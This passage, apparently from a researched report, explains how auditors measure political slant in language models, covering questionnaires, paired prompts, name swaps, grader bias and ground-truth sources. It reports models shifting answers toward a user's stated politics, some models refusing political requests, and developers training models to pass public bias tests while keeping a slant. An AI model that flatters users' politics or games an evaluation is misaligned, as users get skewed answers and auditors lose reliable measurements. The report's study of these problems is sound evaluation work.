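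This test is not conclusive, because all three people were still filling in surveys or doing homework, and the format may matter more than the person. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, warns that a model that recognises a multiple-choice test may answer according to how it expects to be scored. In an experiment with longer requests, language models distinguished templated prompts from real ones much more sharply than human annotators did. Chalkidis did not test whether recognising a prompt as artificial changes a model's answers.

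The politeness explanation also has a weakness. Politeness might soften an answer, but here it would have to reverse the apparent politics of most of the models. The models may have responded to "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as if it were an instruction to play a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed. It can't be the whole explanation, because the answers also moved to the right, though by less, when the asker claimed only to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

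On balance, the left lean looks like a real default, since no one has yet removed it by presenting the model with a neutral asker. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves call it real and do not claim that it would vanish under a neutral prompt. There is strong evidence that a stated identity can override the lean, but only weak evidence that the lean comes from accommodation to the auditor.

### A user's identity and a user's opinion

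A user who writes "As a conservative Republican" states a political identity but not an opinion on the question. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated these two cues in 13 models. They wrote 450 short news items on policy, each with evidence for both sides, and asked the models to comment in their own words. Some prompts added a profile of the user's political group, some added a first-person argument for one side without indicating who was making it, and some added both. Three grader models scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

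Most models responded to both identity and stated opinions, but the models most sensitive to one were usually among the least sensitive to the other. Across the 13 models, the two sensitivities had a correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5's comments for right-leaning and left-leaning groups were up to 15.8 points apart, but it moved away from opinions that users stated, with a gap of 5.2 points. Llama 3.3 had a gap of 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion. An auditor who tested for accommodation only with stated opinions would have passed Kimi K2.5, although it was one of the models most affected by identity.

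Shifts caused by identity were also harder to spot in the text. The graders found that 9% of comments left out one side's facts when the prompt contained neither an opinion nor an identity, compared with 28% when the user stated an opinion and 20% when the prompt gave an identity.

The separation was not perfect, because the group profiles included some opinions. The profile for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", for example, included a preference for military strength over diplomacy, and diplomacy was one of the five policy areas. The scores are also approximate, since the graders' ratings had a correlation of only 0.63 with people's ratings on a sample of 100 comments.

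### What happens in real accounts

A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may reveal a user's party, which few people state before asking a question. A Princeton team measured the effect of this memory just before the 2026 midterm elections and published preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Between 31 October and 3 November, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions from their own accounts. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

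Each account sent every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much ChatGPT's answers varied by chance. Two grader models from different companies then rated each of the four answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). The graders were not shown which answers had used memory. The participants had told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not give ChatGPT this information.

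Memory made a small difference to the answers. An answer written with memory differed from one written without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. It mostly changed what the answers emphasised and made no substantial difference to their tone or sources. The graders found that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate outright, both with memory on.

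Some answers changed by more than the average. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with memory on. The experiment may also understate total personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off.

These effects are tiny compared with those Törnberg and Schimmel found, but the two studies used different models, questions and scales. In the Princeton study, ChatGPT had to infer a user's politics from old conversations, many of which may not have been political. The questions also asked for information or advice, and ChatGPT could answer at length. Models seem able to adapt their answers strongly to a user's politics when the user states them, but ChatGPT seems to have done so only slightly in ordinary accounts.

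### What a score can support

A questionnaire is most useful for comparisons. If two models, or two versions of one model, get the same questions in the same wording from the same asker, many of the distortions affect both and partly cancel out. Graham and colleagues used the Political Compass in this way to compare GPT-4.1 with copies they had fine-tuned on slanted economics answers. Such a comparison also needs a copy fine-tuned on unrelated material, to control for the side effects of fine-tuning.

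An auditor can also treat the change in a model's answers between askers as a result to report. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend publishing the scores for several kinds of asker and the size of the shift between them. Two models with the same baseline score can respond very differently to a conservative user.

A model's score on a political questionnaire is a poor guide to how it will judge an actual policy. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, and all of them scored to the left of the average member of parliament. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused almost every time. The other eight agreed most with the centre and centre-right parties, and their positions on the questionnaire did not predict their votes. Grok voted yes on only 3 of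 the 48 proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate.

Eight models are too few to rule out a connection, and some may have known the referendum results from their training data. GPT-5.4 sided with the winners in 98% of the referendums. Even so, the prediction failed in this case, and anyone who claims that a questionnaire predicts a model's behaviour would need to show that it does.

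A more basic defect of this method for finding a *hidden* slant is that the questions are public. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a model to give a chosen answer to a known question is trivial. A developer could train a model to answer all 62 statements like a moderate without changing the rest of its behaviour.

Even an accurate score covers only the questions on the test. None of the 62 statements concerns who fired first at Tarn Hill, so a model that wrongly blames the miners could score anywhere on the compass. A score to the left or right also doesn't show that a model has got anything wrong, because most of the statements express values, and the Pew comparison measures only which party's voters a model resembles. To find out how a model handles real requests, an auditor has to examine the longer texts it writes, for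 example by comparing its answers to mirrored requests from each side.

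## Can paired prompts reveal slant without deciding who is right?

Auditors test for unequal treatment with paired prompts, two requests that are identical except for the political side, person or group concerned. If a chatbot writes a much better essay for the soldiers of Tarn Hill than for the miners, an auditor can see the difference without knowing who fired first. The auditor compares the model's two answers with each other, which seems to avoid the historical dispute.

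### Essays for both sides

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an automated test of this kind in November 2025. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts, which combine 150 topics, mostly from US politics, with nine kinds of task. One prompt in each pair might ask the model to argue for a position, write a funny story supporting it, or list the research behind it. The other sets the same task for the opposing position.

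A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads both responses and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. It judges arguments by their evidence and persuasiveness, stories by their creativity and execution, and explanations by their coverage, clarity and accuracy. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, counts a pair as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The tested model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

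Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as equal. Claude ran with a system prompt containing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, so the conditions were not quite equal. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports similar scores for newer Claude models, with 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

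The grader also checked whether each response refused the request or acknowledged opposing views. Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests and Llama 4 refused 9%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic has since reported that Opus 4.8 acknowledges them substantially more often than Opus 4.7.

None of these figures shows which side a model favors. Sonnet 4.5's score means that about 81 of the 1,350 pairs failed. The score would be 94% whether the conservative response was worse in all 81, which would be a slant, or in only 40, which would make the model erratic but not slanted. The figures for refusals and opposing views don't show direction either, because Anthropic averages the two responses in each pair. If a model added caveats only to conservative essays, the average would not show that they were all on one side. Anthropic has released the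 prompts and the grader's instructions, so an outside auditor could count how often each side got the worse response.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses roughly 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with five questions on each, from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". On immigration, the charged liberal question includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is being invaded. The neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

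These questions aren't mirror images, so the grader, GPT-5 thinking, does not compare the answers with one another. It scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- escalating, by repeating and amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
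- covering one side more than the other when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user did not ask for just one;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and the reasoning model o3 scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

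OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those political responses could be biased under the same estimate.

OpenAI's grader has to judge who is right, or at least who is reasonable, because it treats one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". If it classified the soldiers' guilt as a fringe theory, it would not mark down the one-sided answer about Tarn Hill for leaving that view out. OpenAI developed the scoring using example answers that it wrote to follow its own rules for ChatGPT, so the reference is the company's idea of a good answer. Even these examples did not score zero.

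### Changing only the name

An auditor can avoid this problem by putting all the necessary evidence in the prompt. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) had models classify sentences that differed only in a name. In one example, a country published an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification. The right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so any difference between the model's two answers comes from the name.

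Each label has a value, positive if favourable and negative if not. A name's raw score *s* on a sentence is the sum of the labels' values, each multiplied by the probability that the model gives that label. Suppose "credible" is worth +1 and "not credible" −1 (the numbers here are invented). If the model gives "not credible" a probability of 0.90 for Sweden, *s* = 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. If the probability is 0.94 for Algeria, *s* = −0.88. The researchers then subtract the average score of all countries on that sentence and divide by the standard deviation. With an average of −0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.04, Sweden gets +1 and Algeria −1. A country's bias score is the average of these standardised scores over many sentences.

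Elbouanani and colleagues used paired prompts to test 16 models in English, Russian and Chinese. The prompts covered 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, with about 1,000 sentences for each task, and produced 1.9 billion data points. The models favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, Western and wealthier countries over the Global South, and Western companies over others. They also rated defence and pharmaceutical firms lower. Larger models were more biased, and the preference for the West persisted in Chinese and Russian.

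GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences, so the results might not hold for real text. To check, the researchers repeated the test on news articles, social media posts and fact-checked statements, including some about political parties. For the base version of Llama 3 70B, the bias scores from real and synthetic text correlated at between 0.88 and 0.98.

The size of the bias is harder to interpret. In the example above, the model correctly labels both countries "not credible", yet their scores are two standard deviations apart. If names barely affect a model's answers, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes small differences look large. The ranking of names can be reliable even when changing the name almost never changes the model's answer.

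The method could also help with Tarn Hill. The auditor would write an account of a fictional strike with clear evidence that one group fired first, then swap the groups. If the model blames the miners when the evidence is against them but hedges when the same evidence is against the soldiers, it has a slant, and the auditor can establish this without consulting a historian.

### Pairing Reagan with Obama

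Other tests pair subjects that are only roughly equivalent. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to write for and against the subjects in 50 pairs, including Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and Islam and Christianity. When asked to criticise the two religions, GPT-5.5 listed many harms done by Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering a narrower critique of particular laws and movements.

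A grader model scored the answers in two ways. For "Sentiment Consistency", it read both answers together and looked for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as cherry-picking. For "Helpfulness Consistency", it read each answer alone and rated how fully it met the request. A model that hedges every answer can score well on the first measure and badly on the second, while one that writes whatever propaganda the user asks for can do the opposite.

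The second measure is an average over all the answers, so it does not really measure consistency. A model that helped with every left-wing request and no right-wing request would score 50%, the same as a model that half-answered every request.

Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's test on several of the models:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
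|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 looks nearly unbiased in the last column and heavily biased in the first. A grader that looks for 38 techniques will find more differences than one that judges only whether two responses are similarly helpful. Anthropic acknowledges that the more dimensions a test includes, the fewer models will pass. A score such as "90% even-handed" therefore has meaning only within the test that produced it and can't be compared with a score from another paired test.

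The last row shows the effect of training a model for consistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer for each topic. It then rated Qwen3-14B's answers to questions on that topic from 1 (further left) to 5 (further right). The researchers gave the highest reward to answers at the midpoint and multiplied each reward by a helpfulness score, so evasive answers received little or no reward. On other prompts, they rewarded only helpfulness. After training on about 500 prompts of each kind, this small model beat every leading model in the comparison, with GPT-5.5 as the grader.

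That is encouraging for developers, but it also means that a good score is easy to get. A developer could train a model on a thousand prompts about American politics and leave its account of Tarn Hill unchanged. The training also defines balance as the midpoint between two texts that Gemini wrote, and for a question like Eskmoor's, that midpoint lies between a true answer and a false one. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if one text is more extreme than the other, the model learns an off-centre idea of balance.

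### Questions that have no mirror image

Paired prompts can miss slant in answers to neutral questions such as "Who fired first at Tarn Hill?", which have no mirrored version. A chatbot could write excellent essays for both the soldiers and the miners and still blame the miners whenever somebody asks who fired first. To catch this, an auditor has to examine the answers to neutral questions and can't use the model's answer to a mirrored request as the reference.

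Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people rated the answers as less biased and better.

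Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that raters in a later round placed Grok furthest to the left, and that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left lean. People in both parties and independents rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers that leaned their own way.

Public opinion is a sensible reference for questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree. It is a poor reference for Tarn Hill, because if most raters had learned the inquiry's version at school, they would probably rate the one-sided answer as neutral. Hall made a similar point to Harrison, saying that users may consider an incorrect answer neutral and may not see a correct one that way.

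In June 2026, the Washington Post reused the researchers' questions to test six models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, checked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. It was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

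Schaul asked each question five times to check that these results were stable. But the instructions limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. The original study had used the same instructions with a higher word limit. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context, and OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the results.

A critic measured the effect of the word limit by repeating the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With the Post's instructions, the critic got similar results. Without the word limit, GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to 62%, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34%. Claude's share fell from 38% to 17% and then to 9%. The critic then removed questions where few Republicans or few Democrats hold the position the Post assigned to their side, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for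 its resources. This reduced GPT-5.5's share to 16% and Claude's to zero.

Some lean remained, however. When the critic had two newer models grade the remaining answers for any preference between the sides, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's favoured the left at least slightly. An answer can mention both sides and still recommend one. The Post's figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often people get one-sided answers, though they show which side a model chooses when it has room for only one.

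Claude's results also depend heavily on the type of question. Opus 4.7 passed 95% of Anthropic's pairs in April, and two months later its successor gave only the left's arguments in 43% of its answers to the Post. These results are compatible, because a model can argue for either side when asked and still favor one when the prompt doesn't assign a side.

### The problem of false balance

An unslanted model can treat two sides differently if one side is wrong more often. Suppose sides A and B each make 100 factual claims, of which 40 of A's and 20 of B's are false. A model that accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, whoever makes them, would accept 59 of A's claims and 77 of B's.

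| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 57 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 59 |
| Side B | 76 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 77 |

An auditor who compared the totals would find an 18-point gap in favour of side B, although the model holds both sides to the same standard. Closing the gap would make the model less accurate. It would have to accept at least 17 false claims from side A to reach 77, because only 60 of A's claims are true, or reject at least 21 true claims from side B to fall to 59. Critics call the result false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they are not.

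In a well-known example from February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. The Decoder applies the objection to the Post's test, noting that the right-leaning position on some of the questions conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. Phan and colleagues cite evidence that training for truthfulness can itself move a model to the left. If so, an auditor who demanded equal treatment would penalise the developer for making the model more accurate.

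Defenders of paired prompts can reply that symmetry should apply to tone, effort and willingness to help, but not to verdicts. By this standard, a chatbot should help a user write the case for either side at Eskmoor, with equal care and without lecturing anyone. If asked who fired first, it should say the miners did. Anthropic has similar goals for Claude, which include making the best case for most viewpoints on request and presenting several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, while staying accurate on every topic.

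This reply works well for refusals. If a model writes the soldiers' case and refuses the miners', no fact about the shooting is likely to justify the difference. The same is true of insults, moralising and obvious lack of effort.

Paired prompts work less well for comparing evidence. At Eskmoor all the sources blame the miners, so an essay blaming the soldiers has almost nothing to cite. A grader that compares the evidence in the two essays, as Anthropic's does for arguments, would probably fail the pair even if both essays were as good as the sources allow. The model could pass by inventing evidence for one essay or leaving some out of the other, but either would be worse than the uneven evidence.

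The right tone also depends partly on the facts. Writing that the inquiry "established" who fired first while activists "allege" otherwise is unfair to the miners of Tarn Hill, but the same wording would be accurate for Eskmoor. An auditor can demand the same tone for both sides only where the evidence is about equally strong, and someone has to judge whether it is.

The name-swapping test avoids the problem because its evidence is the same whichever name appears, so an auditor can demand identical verdicts. With paired essays, an auditor can detect unequal willingness and effort without ruling on the facts, but can't tell whether a difference in evidence or confidence is justified.

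### The grader's own slant

Most of these tests use a language model as the grader, and the grader may be slanted too. Hall, a paid adviser to Meta, objects that Anthropic and OpenAI used their own models to decide what counts as bias. Hall also reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

Anthropic checked its grader by having GPT-5 regrade part of the data. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, so the graders would often have agreed by chance. Anthropic also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.55, which implies a chance agreement rate of about 82%.

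The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains in its appendix that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was neutral and polite but did not do what the user asked, while Claude marked such pairs as failures. The disagreement matters to auditors because evading only one side's request is a typical sign of slant.

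The two graders could agree perfectly and still share a slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared errors by having 26 models rate about 1,000 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). It compared the ratings with labels that a news aggregator compiles from organisations that monitor media bias. On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points too far left, and they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.1% of far-right ones.

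At the ends of the scale a model can err only towards the middle, so the average errors there give the average ratings, which were −1.70 for far-left articles and +1.12 for far-right ones. The models rated both kinds as more moderate than their labels, especially the far-right articles. A grader that made the same errors would understate a strong slant in either direction, especially to the right, and would often see a left slant in neutral answers. That last error is the opposite of what people usually suspect, which is that a left-leaning grader will mistake left-leaning text for neutral.

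The 2.1% figure probably overstates the problem. The labels mostly describe the outlet rather than each article, so a plain report from a far-right website counts as far right. The models also saw only the headline and first paragraph. They rated one article at a time, whereas in a comparison of two essays, an error that affects both may partly cancel out. Still, an auditor can't fix the problem by choosing a grader with moderate scores on a political questionnaire. Sakhawat and colleagues found practically no correlation between a model's economic position on such tests and its errors on economic news.

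A better precaution is to test the grader with pairs as well. The auditor could take two equally good essays on a fictional dispute, swap the names of the parties, and see whether the verdict changes. Reversing the order of the essays would show whether the grader favors whichever comes first. But a grader that had learned only the inquiry's version of Tarn Hill could pass both checks and still mark down the miners' essay for citing letters it treats as forged.

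## What can serve as ground truth when the facts are disputed?

A grader that has learned only the inquiry's version of Tarn Hill can't correct itself, so the auditor needs an outside reference. Which reference to use depends on the kind of claim, because one that settles a date may be useless for judging a policy.

### Five kinds of claim in one answer

A settled fact is one that people on every side accept once they have seen the evidence. A disputed fact also has a true answer, but the evidence is incomplete or competent people interpret it differently. A forecast is about something that has not happened yet, and a value judgement is about what is good, fair or worth its drawbacks. Word choice and emphasis are a separate matter, because they can slant an answer even when every statement in it is true.

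Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether immigration makes their country less safe, and its reply contains all five kinds (the figure is invented): "The police recorded 1.2 million offences last year. Undocumented immigrants commit fewer crimes than citizens, so admitting more people will not raise the crime rate, and it would be wrong to turn them away."

| Part of the answer | Kind | What an auditor can ask |
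|---|---|---|
| The police recorded 1.2 million offences | Settled fact | Does the figure match the published total? |
| Undocumented immigrants commit fewer crimes than citizens | Disputed fact | Does the model's confidence match the evidence? |
| Admitting more people will not raise the crime rate | Forecast | What happened afterwards? |
| It would be wrong to turn them away | Value judgement | Did the user ask for an opinion, and does the model present this as one? |
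| "Undocumented", not "illegal"; nothing about particular offences | Words and emphasis | Would people on both sides accept this as a fair description? |

An auditor who gave the whole answer a single accuracy score would lose most of this. The sorting also takes judgement, as it does in OpenAI's bias test, and a developer could hide a slant by classifying a disputed fact as settled.

An auditor could compare a model's answer with another model's, which may contain the same errors, or with a government's official position, which may be the source of the slant. The other candidates for ground truth are records, experts, fact-checkers, panels of ordinary people, notes accepted by people on opposing political sides, and forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

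### Records and official statistics

Courts, agencies and statistical offices record what they saw, heard or counted, usually under fixed definitions. Their records are often the best reference available for settled facts. The Tarn Hill inquiry's report is conclusive evidence of what the inquiry found, but much weaker evidence of who fired first, and the coroner's notes, which are just as official, contradict it.

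Inspectors can measure how well a record matches the events it describes. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales compared reports from the public with the crimes that forces had logged, and estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them. A chatbot that repeated the official total would have quoted the statistic correctly but understated the amount of crime, even without counting crimes that nobody reported.

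People can also accept the same records and disagree about what they show. Texas checks the immigration status of people it arrests, which makes its data unusually useful. The libertarian Cato Institute has used this data to argue that illegal immigrants have lower conviction rates than native-born Americans. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less immigration, replied in 2022 that Cato had undercounted illegal immigrants among those convicted, and that for some serious crimes the difference disappears or reverses. They disagree largely about how to count people whom the authorities identified as illegal immigrants only in prison. An auditor who used the official data as the reference would still have to choose a side.

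People usually reject an official record because they distrust the body that made it. The miners' families would have had good reason for distrust in 1921, since the government that appointed the inquiry also employed the soldiers.

### Expert consensus

Some fields have formal ways of finding out what their members agree on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has teams of scientists review the literature and rate the probability of many of their findings on a defined scale, where "very likely" means at least 90%. Where such a process exists, it is probably the strongest reference for a disputed fact, and it can show that a fact is no longer seriously disputed. Most historical and political questions have no such process, so an auditor has to recruit experts and ask them.

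Experts asked individually agree less than the word "consensus" suggests. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checked factual claims in AI-written news reports. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had accepted and an AI judge had rejected. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For instance, experts accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

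Experts can disagree even when they are given the same evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts each checked five claims against the same research abstracts, and agreement stayed low after several rounds of improvements to the task. All five experts found no relevant abstract for three of the claims. For the other two, half of the ten judgements were that no abstract was relevant. Five claims are too few to estimate agreement in general, but the result shows that experts can disagree about whether evidence is relevant to a claim.

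Averaging experts' answers helps when their disagreements are random, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that three experts scoring a chatbot's responses disagreed systematically because they worked from different clinical frameworks. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses, and the experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. An average of their scores could therefore describe a position that none of them held.

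Expertise also helps less with forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did little better on average than simple rules such as assuming nothing would change.

Sceptics argue that expert consensus on politically charged subjects partly reflects who enters a profession, since academics in many fields lean left. An auditor can respond by asking what evidence the experts had examined. For example, every historian of Tarn Hill might have agreed with the inquiry in 1950, but none of them had seen the coroner's notes.

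### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking organisations pick a public claim, research it and publish a verdict, often on a scale. PolitiFact's scale has six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire". Studies of how much fact-checkers agree seem at first to contradict each other.

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports some of the less favourable results. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 articles, which Facebook's systems had picked out as candidates for checking. They all gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles and gave three different ratings to 8.7%. The average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62, and it was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69).

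*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) gives a much more favourable picture of fact-checkers. It compared Snopes and PolitiFact verdicts on 749 claims that both had checked between 2016 and 2022. The ratings were identical for 69.6%. After the researchers accounted for different rating scales, slight differences in the claims, differences in focus and later evidence, one real conflict remained, over whether "anyone" in a politician's column about voter fraud meant immigrants or all Americans.

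The most likely explanation is that Facebook's articles reached the fact-checkers whether or not their claims had clear answers, while Snopes and PolitiFact choose what to check and can drop claims they can't resolve. Only about 6% of Snopes's claims had a match at PolitiFact, and claims that both organisations chose to check are probably easier than most. An auditor who builds a test from published fact-checks will therefore get reliable answers to an unusually easy set of questions.

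Some differences set aside in the comparison also matter for slant. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because the members' office budgets had gone up. The two agreed on all the facts but disagreed about how much weight to give the budget increase.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in checks of Donald Trump's statements as president. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the Washington Post's database of false and misleading claims. But the two organisations' ratings of *how* deceptive a statement was correlated at only 0.45. The Post's database also lacked 22.6% of the statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. Because the Post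 listed only falsehoods, nobody can tell whether it had missed those statements or considered them acceptable.

Many conservatives reject fact-checkers as partisan. In a survey that Allen and colleagues cite, 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans thought fact-checkers were biased. Mark Zuckerberg also cited bias when he announced in January 2025 that Meta would end its partnership with them in the United States. But people seem to object less to particular verdicts than to fact-checkers in general. In one experiment, Trump supporters gave fact-checks an average trust score of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Biden supporters gave them 0.64, according to *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024).

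Fact-checkers are a good reference for settled facts that someone has publicly denied. They are less reliable on disputed facts, especially when judging how wrong a claim is, and they do not claim to settle disagreements about values.

### Politically balanced panels

Panels with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats are meant to answer the charge of partisanship. One ordinary person's judgement is too unreliable to serve as a reference. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that paid online workers rating the truth of political statements reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging many ratings cancels out much of this noise.

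Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate the same Facebook articles from the headline and opening lines alone. With 22 ratings per article and the publisher's name shown, the panel's average correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average, slightly above the 0.62 correlation between individual fact-checkers.

This comparison makes the panel look better than it should, because an average of three fact-checkers is easier to match than any one of them. If the three were equally reliable, we would expect a fourth to correlate with their average at about 0.72. The panel still came remarkably close for people who had done no research. It did worse on articles the fact-checkers had disagreed about. Given one true article and one that was not, the panel rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous about the articles, and 74–78% of the time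 when they had not.

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a larger study, published in *Nature*, that used such a panel. The researchers examined 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who had used a Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had used a Biden one. To compare the two groups' behavior, the researchers had eight fact-checkers and a politically balanced panel rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By either set of ratings, the users of Trump hashtags had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

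The result answers the complaint that liberal fact-checkers produced the difference. It does not show that Twitter was unbiased, and Mosleh and colleagues do not claim that it does. The libertarian magazine Reason objects that "misinformation" is a vague and contested category that can serve as cover for bias, though it accepts that the balanced panel of 970 people addresses this. A more specific weakness is that the ratings partly measure fame, because people mostly distrust news sites they have not heard of, as Allen and colleagues point out.

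A balanced panel would probably judge Tarn Hill better from the documents than from memory. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) found that lay raters who looked for evidence, or read evidence that others had found, agreed more often and showed less partisan bias. Panels are also a natural reference for judging wording and emphasis, which depends partly on how people on each side react to a description.

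### Notes that opponents both accept

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. Until February 2022, this system, Community Notes, labeled a note "helpful" when at least 84% of raters approved of it, so a side with enough volunteers could get any note it liked published. X replaced this rule with a "bridging" algorithm, which requires approval from people who usually disagree.

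The algorithm models each rating as *m* + *g* + *h* + *p* × *q*. Here *m* is a constant, *g* is how generous the rater is, and *h* is how helpful the note is. The positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings are *p* and *q*. The algorithm publishes the note if *h* is at least 0.40.

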